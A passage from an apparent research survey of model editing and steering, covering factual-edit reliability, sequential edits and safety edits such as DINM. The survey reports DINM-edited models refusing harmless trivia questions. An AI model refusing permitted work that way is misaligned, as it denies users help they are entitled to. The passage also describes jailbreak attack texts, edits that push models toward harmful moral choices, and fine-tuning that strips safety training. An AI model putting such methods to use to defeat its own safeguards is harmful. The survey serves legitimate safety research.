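| An instruction comes before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| The model continues from its own words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
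| Answers are either right or wrong | 75.1% | 78.9% | 70.7% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| The output runs to a natural stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

The size of each drop depends partly on the order of the changes. In this order, natural stopping causes the largest drop for every method except GRACE. GRACE's score falls by more than half when a line of instruction is added, probably because the extra line moves most prompts outside the radius around the stored key.

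On the full set of 10,467 questions that Llama-3-8b got wrong, the paper gives higher scores for some methods under WILD: 69.1% for ROME, 64.9% for MEMIT, 56.0% for FT-M, 12.1% for WISE and 1.8% for GRACE. ROME's two scores differ by 13 points. Chance would move a score based on 3,000 questions by only a point or two, so some other setting presumably differed too. The ranking of ROME and FT-M is therefore less certain than the gap between both of them and the older scores.

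### Right answers that don't stop

When an edited model gives the target answer and keeps writing, whether the edit failed depends on what follows. One edited model, asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over, which is irritating but gives the user the right name. Another was asked when April Fools' Day ends. QAEdit's answer is "April 1st", but the model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", which starts with the target answer but is false.

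*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, points out that earlier editing code leaves out the end-of-answer marker that ordinary fine-tuning includes. An edit without the marker teaches the model to begin the answer but not to end it. Part of the 38.5% result therefore comes from how the software prepared its examples, and adding the marker is a simple partial remedy.

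With perfect stopping, the three better methods could reach roughly 71% to 79%, as the fourth row of the table shows. That would be a large improvement, but more than one edit in five would still fail even on the question used to make it.

The judge may also be too harsh. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) object in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* that most correct answers in these collections have fewer than five tokens, while the judge may have to read up to 512. In their test of the editor RLEdit, 72.5% of answers matched the target exactly, but a judge accepted only 58.9%. Exact matching rejects synonyms, so neither score quite measures what a user would care about.

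EasyEdit used teacher forcing to evaluate edits until this research. It now also offers an evaluation under realistic conditions, so anyone who runs the toolkit can check whether an edit works in practice if they know which score to look at.

### A thousand edits in one model

People who maintain a model will want to keep old corrections when they add new ones, so Yang and colleagues also tested sequential editing, with 1,000 QAEdit edits. These are the results for Llama-3-8b under WILD.

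| Method | One edit per model | After 1,000 edits in one model |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 56.0% | 22.9% |
| ROME | 69.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 64.9% | 0.0% |
| WISE | 12.1% | 7.2% |
| GRACE | 1.8% | 2.2% |

Across the three models, reliability averaged 9.3%. FT-M averaged 40.5%, and excluding FT-M lowers the overall average to about 3%. On average, only about a fifth of unrelated answers stayed the same.

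The decline starts within the first 100 edits. In a smaller test, the researchers gave MEMIT five batches of 20 edits and retested every earlier batch after each new one. The first batch did well until later batches disrupted it, and each new batch worked less well than the one before. Yang and colleagues suggest that FT-M lasts longer because it measures the current model's error at every step. ROME and MEMIT rely on statistics from the original model, which describe the edited model less accurately as edits accumulate.

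Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, blame the practice of adding one change after another to the same weights, W₀ + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ and so on. They found that ROME and MEMIT make the edited matrix much larger overall and also increase its condition number, the ratio between the most and the least that it stretches a vector. A high condition number means that small disturbances in the input can have large effects on the output. Their method, MOSE, instead multiplies the weights by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. Since RᵀR is the identity,

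‖RWx‖² = xᵀWᵀRᵀRWx = ‖Wx‖²

for every input x, so the edited matrix stretches each input exactly as much as before.

This stability alone doesn't preserve what a model knows, because a random rotation would keep every length the same and still scramble the outputs. MOSE therefore chooses the matrix R that best keeps a sample of existing outputs in place while moving the edited ones to their targets. The paper reports a 12.08% improvement over earlier methods in sequential editing. That gain is relative to methods that start from a low level, and it doesn't measure how often a model writes a correct answer when generating freely.

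### The case for ordinary fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* attributes much of the failure of sequential editing to the order of training. FT-M normally trains on one edit until the model has learned it, then moves to the next without returning, so later edits overwrite earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole set many times. With 1,000 ZsRE edits, switching FT-M to this order and changing nothing else raised its reliability from 75.3% to 99.7% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 41.1% to 100% on Mistral-7B.

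The researchers then looked for the best part of the model to train. In Llama-3-8B they tried 160 locations, five in each of 32 layers, and almost all of them gave near-perfect reliability. This is further evidence that a model can learn a new fact in many places, regardless of where causal tracing locates the old one. The locations differed more in how well edits carried over to rephrased questions and how well they preserved the model's other abilities. The resulting method, LocFT-BF, trains all or part of a single well-chosen layer on small groups of edits.

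The paper uses WILD to test LocFT-BF and several other methods on free-form answers after 3,000 edits to the same model. It adds the end marker for every method. The ranges below cover three models and three test collections.

| Method | Questions used for the edits | Rephrased questions |
|---|---|---|
| LocFT-BF | 98.9–99.7% | 11.8–75.8% |
| UltraEdit | 33.9–74.2% | 15.3–65.4% |
| RLEdit | 26.1–71.1% | 17.1–63.3% |
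| AlphaEdit | 2.7–94.3% | 2.3–51.2% |
| MEMIT | 10.8–71.9% | 10.1–48.5% |
| WISE | 4.2–38.0% | 3.5–32.5% |

These results show that thousands of lasting edits are possible. LocFT-BF reached 99.8% reliability after 100,000 edits to a model with 72 billion weights, and 57.6% on rephrased questions. UltraEdit and RLEdit, both from 2025, do much better than ROME did in the earlier sequential test, but their scores are far below the near-perfect ones that teacher forcing produces.

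But the change of order doesn't help someone making only one edit, because going through a set of one example many times is the same as training on that edit until the model has learned it. The end marker and the advice on where to train still apply. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* also links the weaker results on rephrased questions to using one question and answer per fact, and recommends adding more examples. CounterFact's rephrased prompts are especially hard because they put irrelevant text before the original question. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) had already shown that fine-tuning with two small modifications could match or beat specialised editors on many edits at once, but it called its single-edit results only respectable.

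AlphaEdit scored 64.5% on ZsRE with Llama-3-8B but 3.3% with Mistral-7B, at least partly because it comes with no settings for Mistral. Gu and colleagues left Mistral out of their own study for that reason and because AlphaEdit scored zero on it. An expert would look for new settings, but a beginner who chose Mistral would find only that the edits didn't work.

### Correcting mistakes that models really make

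A high score after editing is weak evidence that the edit worked if the model already knew the answer. Before any edit, Llama 2 scored 37.5% on ZsRE under the usual evaluation and 61.4% on another common collection, WikiBio. Huang and colleagues therefore built HalluEditBench, a collection of over 6,000 questions that particular models had answered wrongly, across nine domains such as health, geography and business. It includes outdated answers as well as invented ones. For example, a model that names Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist needs an edit to name Jakub Pachocki.

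FT-M had scored almost 100% on the older collections but corrected only around 60% of these mistakes on Llama 2 and Mistral. MEMIT's score fell by a similar amount. GRACE corrected the most mistakes, followed by a simple method that puts the new fact in the prompt.

GRACE's first place here should be treated with caution because it came last in the WILD test. According to Yang and colleagues, HalluEditBench inherited teacher forcing from earlier work. The two studies had similar results when the wording changed. After GRACE edits, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral did worse than before on every type of reworded question that Huang and colleagues tried, including yes-or-no and multiple-choice versions. All the other methods except the prompt-based one improved these answers only slightly or made them worse.

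HalluEditBench also tests locality more strictly than the clock tower question does. After an edit to the model's answer about OpenAI's chief scientist, for example, its answer about OpenAI's chief executive should stay the same. On Llama 3 and Mistral, every method except FT-M and the prompt method left fewer than 40% of such answers unchanged. This is expected for ROME, because the two questions share a subject and therefore a key. Yang and colleagues' single-edit tests found high locality, such as 92% or more for ROME on QAEdit, but they used unrelated questions, so the two results are compatible.

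Finally, the researchers told the edited models up to ten times that the corrected answer was wrong. On Llama 2, the edits quickly failed under this pressure, whatever the method. On Llama 3 and Mistral, edits made with ROME and MEMIT held up well, while those made with GRACE or in the prompt did not. An edit that changes the weights may therefore be less likely to produce the right answer at first but more likely to last when that answer is challenged.

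### Whether the model has absorbed the fact

Gu and colleagues looked for what they call surface compliance, where an edit succeeds when the model writes freely but fails when the model has to choose between the new answer and its original one. One edited model correctly wrote that Superman belongs to the "DC Universe", but chose its original answer, "New Gods", when offered both.

Researchers made 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each of three recent editors. The last column shows how often the model chose the new answer over its old one.

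| Editor | Teacher forcing | Exact match in free answers | New answer chosen over old |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 37.3% |

AlphaEdit's edits passed this test about as often as they succeeded in free-form answers. RLEdit's and UltraEdit's edits hardly changed the model's choice. Both methods score below the unedited model in the paper's text but slightly above it in its table.

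On the edit question, log P(new answer) − log P(old answer) averaged 8.17 for RLEdit. If these are natural logarithms, the new answer was typically about 3,500 (e^8.17) times as probable as the old one. Yet when the prompt included both answers, the model preferred the old one in most cases.

Gu and colleagues conclude that such editors make a model imitate an answer without replacing the belief behind it, but the evidence doesn't fully support this. The old option was the unedited model's own answer, so if the test measured only belief, that model should have chosen it nearly every time. It chose the other answer in a third of cases, so the test must also partly measure how plausible the options are or how good the model is at multiple choice. Still, the result fits Yan and colleagues' finding that a ROME edit adds a new association and leaves the old one in place, in which case seeing the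 old answer as an option may be enough to make the model return to it.

Text supporting the old answer has the same effect. Given such a passage, the AlphaEdit model chose the new answer only 5.9% of the time, less than the unedited model's 14.0%. An outdated document could therefore undo the edit in systems that look up documents before answering.

Edits are also hard to revise. The researchers replaced the 1,000 new answers with false ones and then tried to restore the correct ones. AlphaEdit's share of correct choices was 79.4% after the first round but only 56.8% after the last.

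### Reasoning from an edited fact

MQuAKE, a 2023 dataset, tests portability with multi-step questions that depend on at least one edited fact. In Chen and colleagues' results, Qwen3-8B edited with ROME scored 98.4% on recall of the edited facts but 23.9% on the multi-step questions, slightly below the unedited model's 25.0%.

RippleEdits, which Cohen and colleagues built around the same time, tests a wider range of consequences. For example, if an edit makes one person another's sibling, the model should also treat the second person as the first's sibling. Weight edits often failed to make these related changes, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Results were similar in HalluEditBench. On questions requiring two to six steps, most methods did worse than no edit, and only the prompt method did better, by a small margin.

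Models that reason in writing before they answer might do better, since they can work through the steps. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues tested this in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), using Qwen3-32B on MQuAKE and making all the edits together in one model.

| Method | Edited fact, immediate answer | Edited fact, after reasoning | Multi-step question, immediate answer | Multi-step question, after reasoning |
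|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 78.0% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 7.4% |
| MEMIT | 93.2% | 28.9% | 12.8% | 11.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 97.6% | 35.5% | 17.6% | 14.2% |
| Fine-tuning on reworded questions | 100% | 99.3% | 23.7% | 27.1% |

The first three methods performed worse with reasoning, even on the edited fact itself. In one transcript, a model recalled the edited claim that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, called it "fictional", and went back to what it had learned in training. This response is arguably reasonable, because MQuAKE's edits are often absurd, such as making Swedish the official language of Japan, and a model that checks its claims ought to doubt them.

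That defence doesn't work for the paper's other collection, FictBio, which contains plausible updates such as new company heads. After reasoning, the model edited with AlphaEdit gave the new fact in only 17.5% of cases and answered 3.6% of the multi-step questions correctly. So an edit that works when a model answers immediately can be nearly useless when it reasons first.

Gao and colleagues' own method does far better. For each new fact, a language model writes a short background story, and the model being trained makes up multi-step questions that depend on the fact. The model being trained then learns to answer those questions without seeing the story. When the training included written reasoning, the model reasoned before answering and got 83.0% of MQuAKE's multi-step questions right. On FictBio, training on the answers alone worked better and reached 94.4%. The user could still supply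 just one fact, since software writes the rest, but the model learns from many examples. Replacing the stories with bare statements of the facts lowered the scores substantially. Some of the training text then also contained remarks that the user's fact conflicted with reality.

Chen and colleagues' editor, IBKE, also improves with extra examples. It compresses the information in an edit before changing the weights, to remove details that wouldn't carry over to other questions. With Qwen3-8B, its score on MQuAKE's multi-step questions rose from 47.9% to 88.8% when its training data included the same additions that helped MEND. These scores use the generous top-five scoring, so they aren't comparable with Gao and colleagues' results or with WILD, where the model has to produce the answer itself.

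Even a multi-step question usually has a short answer. Rosati and colleagues' *Long-form Evaluation of Model Editing* (LEME, 2024) checks whether whole passages written by edited models stay consistent with the edit and with themselves. The results had little relation to the usual short-answer scores. ROME and MEMIT made consistent edits within a narrow scope, but the passages drifted from the facts more than with other methods.

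## Tests of behaviour edits that change weights

Behaviour edits are harder to test than factual edits because a person or program has to judge whole replies instead of comparing the output with a short correct answer. Most published tests concern refusals and moral choices, where a judge can at least sort replies into two groups.

### DINM: one refusal, one layer

The strongest published case for changing behaviour from one example is DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring). Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, designed it to make models refuse harmful requests, even those that include text meant to prevent a refusal. Each edit uses one such request, an unsafe answer and a safe answer. ROME can't use this kind of example because a harmful question inside a long role-play has no obvious subject.

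DINM first picks a layer. It runs the model on the safe and unsafe answers, compares the activations h at each layer ℓ, and chooses the layer where they differ most:

ℓ∗ = the layer ℓ that maximises ‖h_ℓ(safe) − h_ℓ(unsafe)‖.

It then adjusts only the second MLP matrix in that layer, the one that ROME also edits. Over ten steps, it reduces the total error

L = 0.1 × L(edit) + L(keep).

The first term, L(edit) = −log P(safe answer | request), gets smaller as the safe answer becomes more likely. The second measures how far the model's predictions on an ordinary question have moved from the original model's.

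The layer search depends less on the example than this description suggests. It selected the last of Mistral-7B's 32 layers for all 1,350 test examples. For Llama 2, it selected layer 29 for 1,147 examples and layer 30 or 32 for the rest. Activations tend to be larger in later layers, so an unscaled distance may favour those layers whatever the example contains.

DINM also uses a second example, the ordinary question, to limit the damage. Its software adds a fixed instruction to the end of every user's query, telling the model to give the correct answer if the request is reasonable. Anyone who runs the edited model has to keep adding that instruction to get the published results, so DINM is partly a prompting method.

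To test it, Wang and colleagues built SafeEdit, a collection of 540 harmful questions in nine categories, such as privacy and illegal activities, and 48 attack texts that can be wrapped around any question. The test set combines 90 of the questions with 15 of the attack texts. For each of the 1,350 combinations, they edited a fresh copy of the model and tested it on that combination and four variations. A classifier trained on hand-labelled answers, which was about 97% accurate, judged whether each reply was safe.

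| Request | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after | Mistral before | Mistral after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one used for the edit | 44.44% | 96.02% | 41.33% | 95.41% |
| Same question, no attack text | 84.30% | 95.58% | 50.00% | 99.19% |
| Same question, new attack text | 22.00% | 77.28% | 47.22% | 95.00% |
| New question, same attack text | 46.59% | 96.55% | 43.26% | 99.56% |
| New question, new attack text | 21.15% | 77.54% | 48.70% | 93.59% |
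| Average of the four variations | 43.51% | 86.74% | 47.30% | 96.84% |

On Llama 2, the edit carried over almost perfectly to new questions but less well to new attack texts. The model seems to have learned to resist one attack text more thoroughly than it learned to recognise harm in general. The pattern is even clearer with FT-L, which produced safe replies to 97.70% of the requests used for the edits, slightly more than DINM, but to only 38.81% of requests in which both the question and the attack text were new.

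A user makes one edit rather than 1,350, so it also matters how much the result depends on the example. Wang and colleagues tested three examples on a common set of requests. With new questions and new attack texts, Llama 2 replied safely 79%, 83% and 87% of the time, up from 52% before the edit. All three results were better than the 77% reached with DPO, a standard training method, using SafeEdit's whole training set. On Mistral, all three examples gave results between 94% and 95%.

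### How much the fixed instruction contributes

The researchers also removed each part of DINM in turn. The percentages below are averages over the same four variations of the request.

| Version | Llama 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.5% | 47.3% |
| Fixed instruction only, no tuning | 65.3% | 74.3% |
| Tuning only, no fixed instruction | 77.7% | 75.7% |
| Tuning a randomly chosen layer | 76.0% | 67.2% |
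| DINM without the ordinary question | 88.4% | 96.8% |
| Full DINM | 86.7% | 96.8% |

The instruction alone produces about half of the improvement. Comparing DINM with the original model therefore overstates the edit's effect. Wang and colleagues also tried a blunter instruction to refuse unsafe requests, which made the edited models even safer but weakened their other abilities more.

The tuning does contribute, since it raises Llama 2's score from 43.5% to 77.7% even without the instruction. The choice of layer also matters. On Mistral, tuning a random layer with the instruction did worse than using the instruction alone. The ordinary question hardly affects these scores, which is unsurprising because it is meant to protect unrelated answers.

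### Safe answers that are not refusals

A classifier that detects harmful content will pass a reply that has no content. Wang and colleagues noticed that models edited with DINM often repeated the same sentence in their replies and sometimes refused harmless trivia questions. In one of their transcripts, Mistral refuses clumsily, apologising and then repeating that it would be illegal and unethical to assist.

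Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, found much worse cases. In their example, the word "Car" repeats until the end of the reply. A grader may count such degenerate (broken) text as a success, and they call the resulting improvement in safety scores pseudo-detoxification. To measure it, they wrote a detector that flags a reply if one token dominates it, repeated phrases cover most of it, or it ends in a loop. The detector catches only severe repetition, so it probably misses other broken replies.

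In a test of DINM on six models with 50 SafeEdit requests, the edits removed nearly all the unsafe replies, but the output of Llama 3 8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B consisted almost entirely of repetition. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe replies without noticeable degeneration. The usual safety score doesn't reveal the problems in the other five models.

These findings don't quite refute the original results, because Dong and colleagues applied the same settings to all six models in this comparison, with a learning rate 50 times the one Wang and colleagues had used for Mistral. Such a strong edit might be expected to break the model, but weaker edits didn't solve the problem. Raising the learning rate or the number of steps made unsafe replies rarer but repetition more common, and at low learning rates many unsafe replies remained. No setting nearly eliminated both in Mistral.

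Dong and colleagues then chose settings for each model by counting a reply as a failure if it was unsafe or repetitive. This measure is fairer than safety alone, but the chosen settings did not always work as well on a second set of requests. A beginner would have no reason to suspect this, because the safety score would look excellent either way.

### Several targets and other languages

Making a model safer will probably require fixing its replies to more than one request. Dong and colleagues made ten successive DINM edits to the same model and tested all ten requests after each edit. Failures fell steadily only on Llama 2. Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3-8B became severely repetitive, while on Ministral the edits interfered with one another and unsafe replies increased. Even Qwen2-7B, the best model in the earlier test, got worse after more than eight edits. The researchers tried only one order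 of edits, so another might have worked better, but a dependable method shouldn't rely on the order.

They also translated 100 requests into eight other languages. For Qwen2-7B, two people fluent in Chinese and English checked the automatic judge's decisions and agreed with at least 95% of them. The table shows how many of the 100 requests still got an unsafe reply. Before editing, the judge rated 84 replies in English and 86 in Chinese as unsafe.

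| Method | Language of the edit | Language of the test | Unsafe replies, automatic judge | Unsafe replies, human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINM | English | English | 7 | 3 |
| DINM | Chinese | Chinese | 5 | 3 |
| DINM | English | Chinese | 3 | 2 |
| FT-M | English | English | 31 | 29 |
| FT-M | Chinese | Chinese | 82 | 82 |
| FT-M | English | Chinese | 41 | 41 |

DINM's edits to this model worked in both languages and carried over from one to the other. With FT-M, an edit in English helped more with Chinese requests than an edit in Chinese did. Qwen2-7B with DINM was also the only combination that worked consistently across all nine languages. On the other models, DINM was much less effective, especially in Bengali and Hindi, and in some languages it made Ministral less safe.

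There is one good demonstration that a single example can produce real refusals across different wordings and languages. It used one model, which was already two years old at the time of the study. The same software and kind of example worked much less well on other models of similar size.

### Moral choices in both directions

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether edits can change what a model chooses to do in a moral dilemma. They assembled 1,001 scenarios from ten datasets. In most of them the model has to judge an action, and in the rest it has to say what it would do. In one of the easier scenarios, a student discussing a group project can either share the credit or exaggerate their own part. The researchers edited nine open-weight models, both towards the better choice and towards the worse one.

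Edits with ROME and FT-M were highly effective on the edited scenario, for both beneficial and harmful behaviour. Putting the desired behaviour into the prompt worked less consistently, but it was the only option for the study's 20 proprietary models, whose weights the researchers couldn't change. Those models followed beneficial instructions more readily than harmful ones, a difference that weight edits didn't show. Newer proprietary models were less likely to follow harmful instructions.

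DINM's developers had ruled out ROME for harmful requests, but it succeeded here because the examples take a different form. For the scenarios that ask what the model would do, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 shorten each one to a phrase, such as "discussing group project contributions", and write a question containing exactly those words. The phrase can then serve the same function as a person's name in a factual edit, and the target is a single short action. This makes the edit much more like correcting a fact than teaching a policy.

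Ripa and Davies (2026), in *CounterMoral*, follow the factual format even more closely. Each of their more than 1,200 edits replaces the last word or phrase of a moral judgement. For example, one edit changes what cheating on an exam illustrates from "dishonesty" to "creativity". ROME almost always produced the new judgement on the edited sentence, but how well the edit carried over to paraphrases differed between GPT-2 XL and Llama 2. They ran EasyEdit with its default settings, as a newcomer would, and left out one method, MEND, because it performed so much worse than expected that they suspected an error in the toolkit's code.

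### One dilemma and all the others

*Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* claims that a single edit can shift a model's moral choices in general. Huang and colleagues made one edit, then measured how often the model gave the morally correct answer across a dataset, and repeated this with five different edits. Accuracy rose after beneficial edits and fell after harmful ones, and ROME and FT-M generally caused larger shifts than the prompt did. Judgements about justice and virtue changed most easily, while judgements about duties were harder to change.

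A shift across hundreds of other dilemmas is useful only to someone who wanted a general change. Huang and colleagues include locality in their definition of a successful edit, so by their own standard the shift is a failure. They still present both precision and the broad shift as strengths of the method, though a single edit can't provide both.

A fall in accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean that the model's values changed. Many of the test questions have two possible answers, and the researchers balanced the datasets so that each is correct about half the time. A model that always gave the same answer would therefore score about 50% on these questions, so an edit towards the worse choice could lower accuracy to that level just by teaching the model to prefer one label. Accuracy far below 50%, or a clear rise after a beneficial edit, would be stronger evidence that the edit had changed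 something like a general moral disposition.

### An expert's judgement

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a model score business proposals as a particular expert would. This is subtler than changing refusals or responses to dilemmas, which have only a few possible outcomes. Nine experts from language research and the IT industry had rated proposals on six dimensions, such as technical validity and market size. The researchers used AlphaEdit to change Llama 3.1 8B and counted how often its score exactly matched the expert's.

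On average, the first edit raised this from 16.14% to 21.74%. The best result, 25.37%, came after six edits, and further edits brought no steady improvement. The choice of example also made a large difference. Ten examples, each used alone, gave average gains of 2.54 to 7.97 points, and the same example could help with one expert and do little for another.

Fine-tuning on each expert's scores sometimes raised agreement much more than editing did. For one expert, a small number of edits raised agreement from 9.38% to 20.31%, while fine-tuning raised it to 45.92%. Editing did better than fine-tuning for five of the nine experts, but never by more than five points. Lin and colleagues conclude that editing works when the expert already resembles the model and that fine-tuning is better when the two differ greatly. Their table only partly supports this, because the expert who agreed most with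 the original model gained nothing from editing, and the largest gain, of 24 points, went to one who had agreed with it only 14% of the time.

The edits in these results described the expert's background. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered agreement for seven of the nine, in one case by 13 points. The experts wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have described standards they hadn't applied.

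These low scores look less bad given how often the experts changed their own scores. When they rated some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of their scores were the same, although none had moved by more than a point. Even a perfect copy of an expert might therefore fail this test most of the time. The results look better when near misses are counted, as edits cut the share of scores that were wrong by two points or more from 54.3% to 41.6%. This improvement was still modest, and it was concentrated in qualities that the model could judge from the text. Agreement on technical validity rose by as much as 26 percentage points, while agreement on innovativeness never exceeded 7%.

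### Repairing refusals with one example

The most impressive result from a single example comes from ordinary fine-tuning, without a specialised editor. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) took models whose safety training had been undone by fine-tuning on harmful material and trained each on one more example, a short refusal to help someone get around security checks. The table shows the share of 330 harmful requests that each model answered.

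| Model | Originally | After harmful fine-tuning | After training on one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair also worked after fine-tuning on harmless data, which is probably the more common case. Training Llama 3.1 to write database queries raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 18.5%. Training on one refusal then lowered that rate to 0.0%, and the model's score on database queries stayed at 98.3%. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that refusals weakened in all 21 of its runs that used one common technique to fine-tune on Alpaca, a popular set of general instructions. The median drop was 22 percentage points.

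Pseudo-detoxification probably doesn't explain the repair. The repaired models did about as well as before on mathematics, summarising and general knowledge, and the printed refusal from a repaired Llama model is a normal sentence whose ending comes from the training example. But these tests don't include harmless questions that sound dangerous, so they could miss a model that had become too cautious.

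### Whether the example had to be special

Zhang and colleagues describe their example as "carefully selected", which could mean the result depends on a search no ordinary user would make. They compared 256 candidate refusals to find one that would make the damaged model behave like the original on harmful requests and like the fine-tuned version on its new task. This search requires the original model, harmful requests and task data, so the selection uses far more than one example even though the final training doesn't. In a separate experiment, they drew 10,000 candidates from three public datasets.

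But the search explains only a small part of the effect. Repairing a damaged Llama 2 with other examples gave the following results.

| Example used for the repair | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| None | 95.2% |
| Three general refusals | 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.3% |
| Refusals about one topic, best of eleven | 0.6% |
| Refusals about one topic, worst of eleven | 16.4% |

Even the worst example removed about 79 of the 95 percentage points. A careful choice mattered for the last 16, and a user could get most of that benefit by writing a general refusal instead of one about a narrow topic such as malware. This comparison covers only one model and one example per topic, so another example could do worse. The GPT-4.1 result isn't a one-example repair, because the company's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples.

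One of the examples chosen from the public datasets is barely a refusal. The user asks to hear something bad, and the model replies that it doesn't understand. Training on this exchange still brought damaged versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 down to 0.0%. The exchange contains too little to have taught the models which requests are dangerous, so training on it must have restored something they had already learned.

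After the repair, Mistral still answered more harmful requests than Qwen, and Qwen more than Llama, as they had before any damage. This also suggests that the example did not teach a new rule about refusing, because a new rule would probably not have returned each model to near its own starting point. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* offers a likely reason. As its title states, a simple classifier reading a model's activations can still recognise harmful requests after fine-tuning has weakened the refusals.

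Zhang and colleagues explain the repair through gradients, the directions in which training pushes the weights. They found that 20 directions account for 86% to 95% of the push from a refusal, depending on the model, and conclude that safety depends on a few directions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each token adds only one column times one row to a weight matrix's gradient. A text of 30 tokens therefore can't push the matrix in more than 30 independent directions, whatever it is about. Their other measurement is more informative. On a scale from 0 to 1, the main directions for a single general refusal overlapped with those for the whole set of refusals by 0.75 to 0.94. If most refusals push a model in nearly the same direction, training on one can have much the same effect as training on all of them.

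### Which behaviours one example has moved

The repair experiments suggest that one example is often enough to make a model use a behaviour it already has, such as refusals that fine-tuning has suppressed. One example can also change the model's choice in a particular scenario, in either direction, if a short phrase identifies the scenario as clearly as a name identifies a person.

The evidence is much weaker when the example has to teach the model the behaviour. DINM, which tries to make models safer than their developers left them, succeeded convincingly on only one of six models after a check for broken text. Scoring proposals the way an expert does is even further from anything the model already does on request, and one example changed agreement with the expert by a few points.

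Many edits that ordinary users would want fall between these cases. A model can already apologise for a late parcel and recognise a legal question, but it hasn't learned that one shop always offers to trace the parcel or that one company never gives legal advice. None of these experiments tested such a rule. Work on tone and personality has mostly used steering vectors.

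## Tests of steering from one example and from many

Steering has a clear advantage for the owner of the curt shop model because removing the vector restores the old manner if the new one turns out badly. In the EasyEdit2 experiments, Xu and colleagues tried to make a model's text less toxic or more positive, using 2,000 training examples for each goal instead of one.

The toxicity test, which the paper calls safety, gave each model 1,200 openings from a public collection to continue. An automatic service rated the continuations, and the score is the percentage that fell below a toxicity threshold. For the other goal, a classifier was used to count positive outputs. The table compares CAA, which averages over many pairs, with three other methods. STA refines CAA's vector with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into features that are easier to interpret. LM-Steer trains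 a small change to the last stage of the model, and the third method adds an automatically written prompt.

| Method | Gemma-2-9B, non-toxic | Gemma-2-9B, positive | Qwen2.5-7B, non-toxic | Qwen2.5-7B, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.29% | 59.38% | 58.38% | 55.54% |
| CAA | 64.72% | 72.76% | 66.88% | 66.32% |
| STA | 63.55% | 72.78% | not available | not available |
| LM-Steer | 63.8% | 60.38% | 73.47% | 59.38% |
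| Automatic prompt | 58.96% | 66.96% | 60.13% | 62.16% |

CAA's gain of 6 points in non-toxic outputs on Gemma is too large to be chance with 1,200 prompts, but modest. Steering reduced the share of toxic outputs from about 42% to 35%. The sentiment gain of 13 points is larger, though more than a quarter of the steered outputs still weren't positive. On Qwen, LM-Steer did best against toxicity but hardly improved sentiment, and its fluency score in the sentiment test fell from 5.03 to 3.32.

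The evidence for steering from a single example is an online demo and a handful of selected cases. These show that steering can visibly change a reply, but not how often a vector from one pair does so. Xu and colleagues also report that results can improve and worsen several times as a vector's strength increases. They suggest that one vector may contain competing objectives, or that the model's activations don't respond in a simple linear way. Someone with one example and no test set would have trouble finding a good strength.

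### What averaging does to the vector

A small calculation shows how much it matters that averaging cancels accidental differences between the texts. Suppose that each pair's difference contains a shared part of length 1, in the direction the user wants, and an unwanted part of length 3, at right angles to it and unrelated from pair to pair. With N pairs, the shared part keeps its length and the unwanted part shrinks to about 3/√N. The cosine of the angle between the resulting vector and the wanted direction, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle, is then about

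1 / √(1 + 9/N).

| Pairs | Length of the unwanted part | Cosine with the wanted direction | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.32 | 72° |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 43° |
| 40 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 25° |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 17° |

The steering vector from one pair pushes the model as far in the intended direction as the vector from 100 pairs does, but it also pushes three times as far in unintended directions. Reducing its strength doesn't help, because that shrinks both effects by the same proportion.

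Real vectors behave much like this. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Tübingen, Braun (2025) computed CAA vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2. For each behaviour, he compared a reference vector computed from 500 pairs with vectors computed from smaller random samples, drawing 25 samples of each size. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity to the reference was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. The samples came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, which raises these figures slightly.

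Braun's smallest samples in this test had 15 pairs, but the formula gives a rough estimate for one pair. If a behaviour only just reaches a cosine of 0.9 with 100 pairs, the unwanted part of each difference must be nearly five times as long as the shared part, and a single pair would have a cosine of about 0.2.

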